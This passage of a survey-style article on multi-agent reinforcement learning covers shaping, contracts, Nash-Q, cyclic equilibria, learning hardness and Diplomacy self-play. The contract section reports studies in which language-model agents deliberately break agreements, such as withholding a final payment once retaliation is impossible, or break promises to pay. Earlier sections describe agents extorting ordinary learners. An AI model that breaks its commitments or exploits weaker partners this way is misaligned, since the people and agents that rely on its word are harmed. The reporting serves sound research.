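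COALA-PG was also tested in a game about a polluted river. Two players pick apples in an orchard, where the apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Either player can spend time cleaning the river, but both benefit, so each prefers that the other do it. A player can also zap the other, which freezes it for a few steps. COALA-PG agents got ordinary learners to do most of the cleaning. The ordinary learners still earned more on average than they did against agents trained with other methods, because the river was cleaner and there was less zapping. After training in mixed groups, COALA-PG agents divided the cleaning fairly evenly among themselves and zapped each other less.

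*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method. Its agents are sequence models, neural networks that take the whole history of a game as input and can adapt to a partner as they play. Each agent played half of its training games with another learner and half with a partner that followed a randomly chosen fixed policy, without being told which kind of partner it had. With this mix of partners, ordinary reinforcement learning was enough to produce cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

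Training with varied partners taught the agents to work out whom they were facing and respond well, which made them open to extortion by other learners. As in the earlier study, mutual extortion led to cooperation. Agents that trained only with each other defected, and so did agents told at the start who their partner was. Weis and colleagues suggest that the method could scale to large models, which already learn from varied data and adapt within a conversation. But their evidence comes from small networks in a single two-player game.

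So shaping can lead to fair cooperation, but this depends on the other learners. Two equally capable agents may settle on an even split, while a capable agent that meets a simpler one has an incentive to exploit it. The designer of the simpler agent cannot prevent this by making it better at finding its best response, because that only makes it easier to extort.

### Changing the game with contracts

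Another approach is to change the rewards instead of the learning algorithms. Suppose the two agents in the prisoner's dilemma sign a binding contract under which an agent that defects pays the other 2.5. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| A defects | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is now dominant, and any payment above 2 would have the same effect. The contract only moves reward between the agents, so it doesn't change the total in any cell. If both agents cooperate, neither pays the other.

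*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), by Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, extends the idea to Markov games. Before play starts, one agent proposes a contract, which takes effect only if all the others accept it. Their theorem concerns subgame-perfect equilibria, in which the agents' policies remain best responses to one another from every point in the game, including points that they never reach. It states that every such equilibrium has the highest possible welfare, provided that

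- the game is fully observable, so payments can depend on the true state and on everyone's actions
- the set of possible contracts is rich enough, with payments large enough to outweigh any gain from breaking the agreement
- the contract is binding, so payments happen automatically.

The proposer aims for the highest possible welfare because settling for less would reduce its own return. Let W be that welfare and dⱼ the return agent j expects if someone rejects the contract. The proposer can choose a deterministic joint policy that achieves W, attach a heavy fine to any deviation, and add payments that leave every other agent j with just over dⱼ. The others accept, and the proposer keeps almost all of W minus the sum of their dⱼ. No acceptable contract can give it more than that difference, because the others will not accept less than dⱼ and the total cannot exceed W.

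The argument also shows that the proposer gets nearly all the gain from a contract. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents would get 1 without a contract. If A is the proposer, it can charge B a fee of almost 2 for joining. Both then cooperate, and A ends up with nearly 5 and B with just over 1. If B proposes, the payoffs are reversed. Contracts remove the inefficiency but don't settle how to divide the surplus, on which the fairness criteria disagreed in the doorway example. The guarantee can also fail if several agents are allowed to make proposals.

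The theorem also assumes that agents can transfer reward one for one. In a simulation, a program can subtract a number from one agent's reward and add it to another's. This in effect fixes an exchange rate between the two reward functions, which makes "highest welfare" well defined. Outside a simulation, agents must transfer something both owners value, such as money, and the outcome with the highest total in money may not be anyone's idea of the best one. The total also leaves out everyone outside the contract, including the customers of pricing agents that agree to keep prices high.

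Christoffersen and colleagues tested much simpler contracts than the theorem allows, in which the agents had to agree on only a single number. In Cleanup, a larger version of the river game, the number set how much reward an agent received from the others for each piece of pollution it removed. In Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples, so a group that picks a patch bare destroys it. The number there set how much reward an agent lost for picking apples in a sparse patch. In both games, agents with contracts earned a higher total reward than agents that learned separately without them.

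Such contracts work only if the designer knows which behaviour to reward. The agents also have to learn how to play under each contract before they can judge whether to sign it. Haupt, Christoffersen and Damani (2024) address this in *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a longer version of the study, by training agents under many different contracts before they negotiate. They also prove that a richer set of contracts leads to higher welfare even when agents cannot observe everything, though the best possible total is then no longer guaranteed.

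### Contracts between language-model agents

Language models can write their own contracts, so the designer does not have to choose one in advance. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues tested this with a board game in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026). Two players cross a small grid of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour to enter each square. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. They score points for reaching the goal and for every chip they have left.

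In the basic version, players can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing forces them to pay. Averaged over six models, players failed to keep 32% of these promises, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model. Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract first. In one version, a program made the agreed payments. In another, a separate language model read the negotiation at each turn and decided whether the contract covered a move.

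Automatic contracts raised the players' total score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 79% of games with an automatic contract, 61% without a contract and 46% with a natural-language contract. Natural-language contracts did worse even though they covered about as many squares as the automatic ones. Players who had them made fewer additional trades, apparently because they thought the contract already gave them all they needed.

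On boards where one player could reach the goal alone, automatic contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger player's. In theory, the stronger player should be able to demand most of the gain. These models often agreed to equal numbers of payments instead, which gives the stronger player's owner little reason to use contracts. The models were small or fairly old by late 2026, and each played only against a copy of itself.

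In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) studied newer models and contracts that nobody enforces. In their scenario, a customer and a catering supplier agree on a schedule, then the customer pays and the supplier delivers in alternating weeks. To measure which models kept their word, they gave the models ready-made contracts and paired each with a programmed partner that complied as long as the model did.

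As customers, GPT-5.6 Sol agents broke the contract first in 90% of games, usually by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived. This raised their average score about 6% above that of a programmed customer that kept to the contract. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract in 42% of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%, compared with 3% for a programmed supplier that tried to comply and sometimes could not. Making the contracts easier to fulfil did not make the models break them less often. An analysis of the models' written reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56% of the suppliers'.

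The timing of the customers' breaches fits the theory of repeated games. Once all the food has arrived, the supplier can no longer retaliate. If two agents know which round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma is the last, both should defect in it. Their choices in the second-to-last round then cannot affect the last one, so they should defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The models had instructions to maximise their own utility in a game with no penalty for breach, so their behaviour partly results from the task.

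Enforcement would be difficult here even with a court. Only the supplier sees its stock, its costs and how much food has spoiled, so the customer cannot easily tell bad luck from cheating. The theorem on contracts avoids this problem by assuming full observability.

Sajja and Zimmermann also instructed the models not to break a contract first, or told them they would deal with the same partner again. Breaches fell to between 3% and 13% of games. The models' scores fell too, and as suppliers they did considerably worse than the programmed supplier that complied. An owner who cares only about the score would be tempted to remove those instructions, unless other owners can see whether an agent has them and refuse to deal with agents that don't.

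## A two-state game that defeats value iteration

Contracts and payments change the game that agents play. A designer who cannot change the game needs an algorithm that finds a solution with the conflicting rewards as they are. By the mid-1990s, algorithms based on value iteration existed for single agents and for zero-sum games. Value iteration starts with a guess of each state's value and updates it repeatedly, using the maximum for a single agent and the minimax value for opposed rewards. For all other games, the natural choice for the update was the payoff of a Nash equilibrium.

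### Nash-Q and its relatives

Hu and Wellman (1998), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the algorithm that became Nash-Q. Each agent estimates a value Qⱼ(s, a) for every agent j, state s and joint action a. In each state, these estimates form a payoff table. The agent computes a Nash equilibrium of the table and takes its payoffs as the new state values,

Vᵢ(s) ← Nashᵢ(Q₁(s, ·), …, Qₙ(s, ·)),

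where Nashᵢ is agent i's expected payoff in that equilibrium. To estimate the other agents' values, it has to observe their rewards as well as their actions.

The doorway has three equilibria with different payoffs, so its value is undefined until both robots pick the same one. If each robot's program uses the equilibrium that pays its own robot the most, both programs value the doorway at 3, and the error carries over to the value of every earlier state that leads there. Hu and Wellman acknowledged that a game with several equilibria would need additional techniques.

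Their convergence proof also had a gap. *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling, 2000) gives a counterexample to a lemma it relied on. The repaired result covers two cases. In one, every payoff table has a joint action that gives all agents their highest payoff. In the other, every table has a saddle point, an equilibrium in which no agent suffers if another deviates. These cases closely resemble shared-reward and zero-sum games, for which algorithms already existed. The condition must also hold for the estimated payoff tables at every stage of learning. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: a critical survey*, considered this extremely unlikely and hard to check in advance.

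Nash-Q can work even when the condition fails. *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) reports tests on two small grid games that both violated it. Nash-Q always converged in the game with a single set of equilibrium values, but sometimes failed to converge in the other, which had three. Nash-Q agents were more likely than ordinary Q-learning agents to find a jointly optimal path, and both agents did better even when only one of them used Nash-Q.

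Littman's Friend-or-Foe Q, from 2001, avoids computing equilibria. A Friend-Q agent values a state at its own highest payoff over all joint actions, and a Foe-Q agent uses the minimax value, as in the soccer game. Neither needs to know the other agents' rewards, but each relies on a guess about those agents' intentions. At the doorway, two Friend-Q robots would each expect a payoff of 3 and go, while two Foe-Q robots would mostly stand still.

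Correlated-Q, by Greenwald and Hall, instead uses a correlated equilibrium of the payoff table, which a linear program can find. It still has to choose one of many, and its variants choose the one that maximises the sum of the payoffs, the smallest payoff, the largest payoff or the payoff of one favoured agent. Correlated-Q converged in Greenwald and Hall's experiments, but they had no proof that it always would.

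### Keep or send

*Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) showed that no update rule of this kind works in general. Its counterexample has two states and no randomness. Only Player 1 has a choice in state 1, and only Player 2 has a choice in state 2. The player whose turn it is can "keep", which leaves the game in the same state, or "send", which moves it to the other one. The discount factor is 3/4.

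| State | Action | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Player 1 sends | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | Player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | Player 2 sends | 0 | 0 |

Each player earns 1 per step by always keeping, for a return of 1/(1 − 3/4) = 4. Player 1 prefers to be in state 2 while Player 2 keeps, and Player 2 earns 3 whenever Player 1 sends. The next table gives the returns for each pair of deterministic policies, with Player 1's return from state 1 first and Player 2's return from state 2 second.

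| | Player 2 keeps | Player 2 sends |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps | 4, 4 | 4, 0 |
| Player 1 sends | 9, 4 | 0, 5.14 |

The 9 is 3/4 × 12, because Player 1 gets 0 for sending and then 3 on every later step. The 5.14 solves v = 3/4 × (3 + 3/4 × v), because Player 2 gets 3 every other step.

In every cell, one player wants to switch. If both keep, Player 1 prefers to send. Once Player 1 sends, Player 2 prefers to send too, since 5.14 is more than 4. Player 1 then gets nothing and goes back to keeping, and then Player 2 does too. So the game has no deterministic stationary equilibrium, although both players always know the state and never move at the same time. In chess and other zero-sum games with alternating moves, deterministic policies are enough for an equilibrium.

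Fink's theorem guarantees that a stationary equilibrium exists, and both players must randomise in it. If either played deterministically, the other would have a single best response and the cycle above would start. A player randomises only if both of its actions have the same value, and this condition determines the equilibrium.

Let Player 1 send with probability p and Player 2 with probability q.

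1. Keeping forever is worth 4 to Player 1 in state 1, so V₁(1) = 4.
2. Sending must also be worth 4. It pays nothing at once, so 3/4 × V₁(2) = 4 and V₁(2) = 16/3.
3. In state 2, Player 1 gets 0 + 3/4 × 4 = 3 if Player 2 sends and 3 + 3/4 × 16/3 = 7 if Player 2 keeps. Therefore 7 − 4q = 16/3, and q = 5/12.
4. By the same argument, V₂(2) = 4 and V₂(1) = 16/3. In state 1, Player 2 gets 3 + 3/4 × 4 = 6 if Player 1 sends and 3/4 × 16/3 = 4 if Player 1 keeps. Therefore 4 + 2p = 16/3, and p = 2/3.

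This is the only stationary joint policy that is an equilibrium from both states. (If play always began in state 1, it would also be an equilibrium for Player 1 to keep forever while Player 2 planned to send, because play would never reach state 2, where that plan would matter.) The players therefore don't have to choose among equilibria, but both could do better than they do in this one. Starting from state 1, it gives Player 1 4 and Player 2 about 5.33. If Player 1 always sent and Player 2 always kept, they would get 9 and 6.

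### The same action values, two different equilibria

In the equilibrium, keeping and sending in state 1 are both worth 4 to Player 1, while for Player 2 keeping is worth 4 and sending is worth 6. In state 2, both actions are worth 4 to Player 2, while for Player 1 keeping is worth 7 and sending is worth 3. The player who chooses in each state values both actions equally, so any probability of sending looks equally good to that player. The right probability is the one that makes the *other* player indifferent, and a learner cannot work it out from these eight action values alone.

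Zinkevich and colleagues proved this for every two-player, two-state game with deterministic transitions, alternating control, at most two actions per player and no deterministic stationary equilibrium. Each such game has a counterpart with the same states, actions and transitions but different rewards. The two games have identical equilibrium action values, but each has a different unique stationary equilibrium.

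If, for example, Player 1's reward for sending rises from 0 to 1/4, and its reward when Player 2 keeps rises from 3 to 13/4, step 2 becomes 1/4 + 3/4 × V₁(2) = 4, so V₁(2) = 5. In state 2, Player 1 still gets 3 or 7, so 7 − 4q = 5 and q = 1/2. All eight action values stay the same, but Player 2 now has to send with probability 1/2 instead of 5/12, so no procedure that derives a policy from action values alone can be right in both games. Storing the state values too might solve the problem, because 7 − 4q = V₁(2) then gives q, but Zinkevich and colleagues knew of no algorithm that did this.

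Value iteration never even reaches these values. Because only one player moves in each state, Nash-Q and every version of Correlated-Q follow the same rule here, which is that this player takes its better action. Unlike a maximum or a minimax value, the result can jump. A tiny change in Player 1's estimates can switch it from keeping to sending, which moves Player 2's value for state 1 from 4 to 6. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that value iteration starting from zero never converges to the equilibrium values in this game, whichever equilibrium it selects in each payoff table. Friend-Q and Foe-Q do converge, but to the wrong policies. Both players send under Friend-Q, and both keep under Foe-Q.

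### Cyclic equilibria

Value iteration does not wander at random in this game. Starting from zero, it repeats the same five pairs of policies from the second round on:

1. Player 1 sends, Player 2 keeps.
2. Both send.
3. Player 1 keeps, Player 2 sends.
4. Both keep.
5. Both keep.

Zinkevich and colleagues proposed treating the whole cycle as the solution. A cyclic equilibrium is a finite sequence of stationary joint policies that the agents follow in order and then repeat, where no agent can gain by deviating at any stage. An ordinary stationary equilibrium is a cycle of length one. Value iteration works backwards in time, so the agents play its policies in the reverse of the order it computed them.

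Play in the two-state game soon settles into a five-step cycle in which Player 1 sends at once, then Player 2 keeps for three steps and sends the game back. Player 1 earns 9 per cycle and Player 2 earns 6, or 1.8 and 1.2 per step. Both do better than in the stationary equilibrium, where they average about 1.21 and 1.13.

The arrangement depends on a shared clock. If Player 1 keeps for one extra step, Player 2 still sends at the scheduled time, so Player 1 loses a step in which it would have earned 3, and its return falls from 6.82 to 5.57. Unlike tit-for-tat and other forms of retaliation, a cyclic policy follows its schedule regardless of what the other agent did. But the agents have to agree on the time and on which cycle to follow, which is difficult for agents from different owners.

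Zinkevich and colleagues proved that in every game of this two-state type, value iteration reaches a cyclic equilibrium after finitely many rounds if it selects equilibria by their total payoff. They then tried value iteration on larger random games, where rewards were whole numbers from 0 to 99, each joint action led to a randomly chosen state, and the discount factor was again 3/4.

The first set of tests used games with two to five states and two to ten actions, in which two players controlled alternate states. Of the games in which value iteration failed to find a stationary equilibrium, 48% had no deterministic one, while the rest did. If cycles of up to 100 steps count as convergence, value iteration converged in 99.99% of all games.

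In the second set of games, players moved simultaneously, and stationary equilibria became harder to find as the number of states grew. In 26% of the largest games with three actions per player, none of the eight update rules reached a stationary equilibrium. Value iteration with the highest-total rule reached a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time. These are small games with random rewards, so the percentages don't carry over to designed environments, but they show that the counterexample is not an isolated case.

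### Learning without the others' rewards

Nash-Q needs to know every agent's rewards, but companies rarely reveal the rewards of their own agents. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) asked what agents can achieve without this information in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*. They call a learning rule uncoupled if an agent's adjustments can depend on its own payoff function and everyone's current policies, but not on the other agents' payoff functions. Nearly every practical learning rule is uncoupled, including the gradient learners in the doorway example.

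Their theorem concerns one-step games and rules of the form dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ), where x lists all the agents' current policies and uᵢ is agent i's payoff function. It states that no such rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game of a certain family, under these conditions:

- The rule is deterministic, runs in continuous time and has no memory beyond x.
- Fᵢ is smooth, and small deviations from the equilibrium die away exponentially.
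- Every game in the family has exactly one Nash equilibrium.
- The family contains all games close enough to one particular game.

So the failure has nothing to do with choosing among equilibria, and it does not depend on the agents being greedy or short-sighted.

One of the two proofs uses a game in which three players sit in a circle and each shows heads or tails. Each wants to differ from the next player. Player i gets aᵢ for showing heads when the next player shows tails, 1 for showing tails when the next player shows heads, and 0 for a match. If all the aᵢ are 1, then in the only equilibrium everyone shows heads with probability 1/2.

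If only a₃ changes, player 1 must show heads with a new probability y = a₃/(1 + a₃) to keep player 3 indifferent, while the others stay at 1/2. A convergent rule must be at rest at this new equilibrium. But player 1's own payoffs have not changed, so an uncoupled player 1 also stays at rest at (y, 1/2, 1/2) in the original game, for every y near 1/2. So player 1 never corrects its own deviations, and by symmetry neither do the other two. The matrix that describes how small deviations evolve therefore has only zeros on its diagonal. Its eigenvalues sum to zero, so they cannot all have the negative real parts needed for the deviations to die away.

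The theorem does not apply to some families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games, where an agent can infer the opponent's payoffs from its own. Uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibria in every game. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half-jokingly, that there must be coordination in either the equilibrium concept or the learning process.

In 2023, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues found a further obstacle that does not depend on uncoupledness. They considered rules that map the current mixed policies continuously to the next ones, even with full knowledge of everyone's payoffs. In some games, no such rule has exactly the Nash equilibria as its long-run behaviour. Long-run behaviour here includes any point the system can keep returning to with the help of arbitrarily small disturbances. Those games are degenerate, but when the target is a sufficiently close approximation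 to equilibrium, the same failure occurs in a set of games of positive measure.

### What memory and chance can do

Agents can overcome part of the obstacle by experimenting at random and remembering a little of past play. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) studied agents that repeat a one-step game, see everyone's past actions and know only their own payoffs. The agents' rules for choosing actions are stationary, meaning they do not depend on which round it is.

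If agents recall only the last round, no uncoupled rule guarantees that play settles on a deterministic equilibrium in every game that has one. Such a rule does exist for two-player games where each best reply is unique. If agents recall the last two rounds, a simple rule is enough for every game with a deterministic equilibrium. An agent repeats its action if no agent changed its action between the two rounds and its own action was a best reply. Otherwise, it picks an action uniformly at random. Eventually the agents play the same equilibrium twice in a row by chance, and then no agent changes its action again.

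This is exhaustive search, and it can be impractically slow. If ten agents have five actions each and only one joint action is an equilibrium, they need around 10¹⁴ rounds on average to play it twice in a row.

When the only equilibria are randomised, whether a rule converges depends on what convergence means. For any bound on payoffs and any margin ε, a rule that recalls enough recent rounds brings the long-run frequencies of play to an ε-equilibrium, where no agent can gain more than ε by switching. But for small ε, no rule that recalls only a fixed number of recent rounds can guarantee that the agents' probabilities in each round converge to an ε-equilibrium. A rule with finite memory can guarantee this, because it can keep a good policy stored as new rounds arrive.

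*Regret Testing* (2006) describes rules that need even less information. Agents ignore the opponent's actions as well as its payoffs, and their behaviour still comes arbitrarily close to Nash equilibrium in any finite two-player game.

Uncoupled agents can find equilibria in one-step games if they experiment at random and remember enough. Hart and Mas-Colell show that no smooth, memoryless adjustment process lets them do so in every game. Most gradient methods are smooth and memoryless.

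### The cost of computing an equilibrium

Even a central computer that knows all the rewards may be unable to find a stationary equilibrium in reasonable time. The relevant class of problems, PPAD, contains search problems that always have a solution. Computer scientists know of no polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest of them, and a PPAD-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem in the class.

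Finding a Nash equilibrium is already PPAD-hard in one-step games with two players. Correlated equilibria are much easier there, because a linear program finds one in polynomial time. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang showed in 2023 that this escape closes in Markov games. According to Garrido-Merchán, they proved that computing a stationary Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even if

- there are only two players, who take turns
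- the discount factor is a fixed constant
- an approximate equilibrium with a fixed margin of error is good enough.

The same restrictions do not make stationary coarse correlated equilibria tractable either. In this looser kind of equilibrium, an agent decides whether to deviate before hearing its recommendation. If the equilibrium must hold from every state, the problem is PPAD-hard. If it only has to hold from the starting point, the hardness result depends on an unproved conjecture called PCP for PPAD. As the two-state game suggests, correlation helps so little when only one player moves in each state because there are no simultaneous actions for a signal to coordinate.

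It helps to give up stationarity and let the policy depend on the time as well as the state. Suppose the agents know the rewards of the two-state game and plan only 20 steps ahead. They can work backwards from the last step, choosing the mover's better action each time, and get an exact equilibrium of the 20-step game. Rewards after that point have a weight of at most (3/4)²⁰ ≈ 0.003, so even in the endless game no player could gain more than about 0.04 by deviating. Value iteration was already producing this policy.

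Learning such a policy from experience is harder than planning it. Daskalakis and colleagues gave a decentralised algorithm that learns a non-stationary coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, with policies that depend only on the state and the time step. V-learning, a related method, produces policies that depend on the history of play. The amount of experience V-learning requires grows with the largest number of actions any one agent has, rather than the number of joint actions.

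Both methods need a source of shared randomness when the agents are deployed, such as the signal at the doorway. Garrido-Merchán considers it an open problem to find a solution concept that uncoupled learners can reach, that works without shared randomness, and that a designer would want. He calls this the most consequential open question for independently deployed systems that must work together.

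Recent guarantees for Nash equilibrium still cover only special classes of games. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) proves that its learners reach approximate equilibria in two-agent zero-sum games and in shared-reward games with any number of agents, with an error proportional to how often they explore. The learners do not use gradients and need very little information. The proof does not cover mixed-motive games like the doorway.

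### What question does equilibrium learning answer?

Better algorithms would not settle whether equilibrium is worth learning. In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (2007), Shoham, Powers and Grenager argued that researchers in the field had not said what problem they were trying to solve. Researchers would define a learning rule and then check whether it converged to a Nash equilibrium, usually when all agents used the same rule. Shoham and colleagues thought this test was not well motivated in itself.

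Their 2003 survey had been especially critical of Nash-Q. An equilibrium describes when learning could stop but not what an agent should do before then. If the agents need an outside authority to tell them which equilibrium to use, it is unclear why they should learn to coordinate at all. An equilibrium of one stage may also matter little when the agents will meet many more times.

Shoham and colleagues illustrate this last point with a one-step game in which the row player's payoff comes first.

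| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down is dominant for the row player, and the column player's best reply is Left, so the only equilibrium gives the row player 2 and the column player 1. If the game repeats and the row player keeps choosing Up, a column player that adapts will learn to choose Right, which gives them 3 and 2. The row player has taught its partner by playing a dominated action. A learner judged only by how well it responds to others would never try this. Standard regret also misses the benefit of teaching, because it measures an agent against opponents whose actions are fixed. LOLA and the other shaping methods later made this kind of teaching an explicit objective.

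Convergence isn't strong evidence of good performance either. Garrido-Merchán analyses the stag hunt with agents that usually choose the better action but sometimes err. As errors become rare, the agents end up hunting hare with probability 0.99995, although both would do better hunting stag together. More training doesn't help, because the learning rule itself favours the safer equilibrium.

Shoham and colleagues could make sense of five separate aims, each with its own test of success.

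| Aim | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| Computational | The learning rule is a convenient way to calculate an equilibrium or another property of the game |
| Descriptive | The rule matches how people, animals or organisations learn |
| Normative | The agents' learning rules are in equilibrium with one another |
| Prescriptive, cooperative | Agents under one designer reach a joint policy with a high value, at a reasonable cost |
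| Prescriptive, non-cooperative | One agent earns a high reward against a stated class of opponents |

Wang and Sandholm's algorithm for shared-reward games falls under the cooperative aim, where equilibrium hardly matters because no agent is free to deviate from its instructions. The comparison of LOLA with ordinary learners is closer to the normative aim, since it concerns which learning rule a designer should choose given the other designer's choice.

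For the non-cooperative aim, Shoham and colleagues required an algorithm to earn nearly the best possible reward against a target class of opponents, nearly its minimax value against everyone else, and a good reward against copies of itself. They presented an algorithm that provably meets all three requirements in repeated two-player games when the target class is opponents with stationary policies. A designer can check whether a learner meets such a standard, but someone still has to choose the target class, and an agent tuned to one class may do no better than its minimax value against opponents outside it.

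The article drew a set of replies in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2007. Peter Stone argued in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question* that many multi-agent learning problems do not fit usefully into game theory, and that it was still unclear how far such learning could succeed in complex settings. In *Agendas for multi-agent learning*, Geoffrey Gordon added two aims that come before learning, modelling the situation and designing the agents' interaction. He also singled out a more demanding target than convergence, which was to reach equilibria, against a wide range of opponents, where no other equilibrium would be better for everyone.

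Garrido-Merchán wrote in November 2026 that the critique "remains unanswered". He advises naming the target before choosing an algorithm, then measuring the result against it. For a game with conflicting rewards, he considers four targets defensible: a coarse correlated equilibrium, the best policy for an agent that can commit first, the highest welfare if the designer controls the rewards, or a best response to a specified population of opponents.

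## Diplomacy: seven players and no policy that is best in every company

Research on the board game Diplomacy ended up pursuing the last of those targets, a best response to a specified population. Researchers first tried self-play, which had worked in chess and Go, but found that an agent's score depended heavily on who the other players were.

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 supply centres on a map of 75 provinces. A player wins by holding 18 centres. On each turn, all players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its province, move, support another unit or carry an army across water. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support, which can come from any player's units. Players therefore need allies, but promises are not binding and only one player can win outright. In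 the full game, players negotiate in private before each turn. In the "no-press" version, they cannot talk and can signal only through their orders.

If nobody wins, a common rule gives player i a score of Cᵢ² / Σ Cⱼ², where Cᵢ is the number of centres player i holds. The seven scores add up to 1, so equally good players average 1/7, or about 14.3%.

### Three voters

Subtracting 1/7 from every score makes Diplomacy a zero-sum game, but the guarantee that a minimax policy gives in soccer or Go holds only for two players. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) points out that any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a bystander who makes no choices and receives the negative of the other players' total reward. In the doorway example, the bystander would get 20 when the robots collide and −4 when one of them passes. The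 robots would still face the same problem, so being zero-sum doesn't rule out any of its difficulties when a game has three or more players.

*Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a voting game that goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern. Three players each vote 0 or 1. If all three vote the same way, everyone gets 0. Otherwise, the two in the majority get ½ each and the third gets −1. The table gives player A's reward.

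| | Others both vote 0 | Others split | Others both vote 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A votes 0 | 0 | ½ | −1 |
| A votes 1 | −1 | ½ | 0 |

"Everyone votes 0" and "everyone votes 1" are both Nash equilibria. If A votes 0 while B and C vote 1, A gets −1, even though each player is following a policy from one of these equilibria and B and C need not intend A any harm.

Even by randomising, A cannot guarantee itself an average reward above −½. If it votes 1 with probability p, it averages −p when B and C both vote 0 and −(1 − p) when they both vote 1, so its best guarantee is −½, at p = ½. The same is true of B and C, so the three guarantees add up to −3/2, although the rewards add up to 0. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' best guarantees add up to 0, by the minimax theorem.

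B and C can hold A to an average of at most −½ if they coordinate by tossing a shared coin and both voting the way it lands. This works even if A knows about the coin. If they randomise independently, A benefits from knowing their probabilities, because it can then always average at least 0.

In other games, even that knowledge is not enough. Ge and colleagues prove that in some symmetric zero-sum games, opponents with fixed but different policies can hold a player below an equal share whatever it does, even without shared randomness. They also show that a learner can secure roughly an equal share if its opponents all use the same policy and change it slowly enough for the learner to model them. A large online platform comes close to meeting both conditions, because it fills every seat from the same pool of players. Self-play from scratch uses no data from that pool, so in the voting game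 it can settle on 0 when everybody else votes 1.

### DORA alone among strangers

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues at Facebook trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games. The method is similar to Nash-Q but works at a larger scale. A player can have more than 10²⁰ legal combinations of orders on a turn, so DORA considers only a short list of them.

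1. A policy network proposes a few dozen plausible actions for each player.
2. A value network estimates what each resulting position is worth to every player, and a regret-minimising procedure finds an approximate equilibrium of this one-turn game.
3. DORA varies the orders of neighbouring units in the best actions on the list, adds any variation that does clearly better against the equilibrium, and solves the one-turn game again.
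4. The players usually act according to that equilibrium. Training then moves the value network towards the equilibrium's values and the policy network towards its action probabilities.

In two-player zero-sum games, an exact version of this procedure provably converges to an equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues tested DORA on a popular two-player variant, France against Austria, with the same map and rules. DORA played 26 games against five strong specialists, including the top-ranked one, and scored 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck in its own randomised moves. Like KataGo, it was still exploitable, and an opponent trained specifically against it won about 90% of games.

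With seven players, the results were qualitatively different. The researchers had one agent play against six copies of another. DipNet imitates human games. SearchBot adds a one-turn equilibrium search to a model of human play. The "human-start" agent trained through self-play much as DORA did, but it began with networks trained on human games and kept taking its candidate actions from the human model during training. Each row gives the lone agent's average score.

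| Lone agent | Among six DipNet | Among six SearchBot | Among six DORA | Among six human-start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-start | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

A lone SearchBot scored 1.1% among six DORA agents, but this doesn't show that DORA is simply stronger, because a lone DORA also scored below an even share of 14.3% among six SearchBots. DORA and the human-start agent each did terribly when playing alone among copies of the other. In a two-player game with a constant total, two agents could not both score below an even share against each other. In Diplomacy they can, because the six copies share whatever the lone agent loses.

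The clearest evidence comes from two runs of DORA that differed only in their random seed. The first scored 7.5% against six copies of the second, and the second scored 3.2% against six copies of the first. Both scores are below 14.3%, an equal share among seven players, so a difference in skill cannot explain them. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the runs converged to different equilibria. Two allies who attack a third power have to agree on which unit moves and which supports it, and a support order has no effect unless it matches the move exactly. Either arrangement works if everyone expects it, as with the private conventions in Hanabi. In Diplomacy, however, a newcomer who guesses wrong also gives six rivals an advantage.

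These tests do not prove that each group was at an equilibrium. A proof would have to show that no lone policy, even one trained for the purpose, could do well among the six copies. DORA's method, like Nash-Q, is not guaranteed in general to reach an equilibrium.

More self-play could even lower an agent's score. The human-start agent scored 36.3% among six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates, but only 28.4% after 300,000. Self-play was enough for superhuman play in six-player poker, though, perhaps because poker gives players few opportunities to cooperate.

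### A penalty for departing from human play

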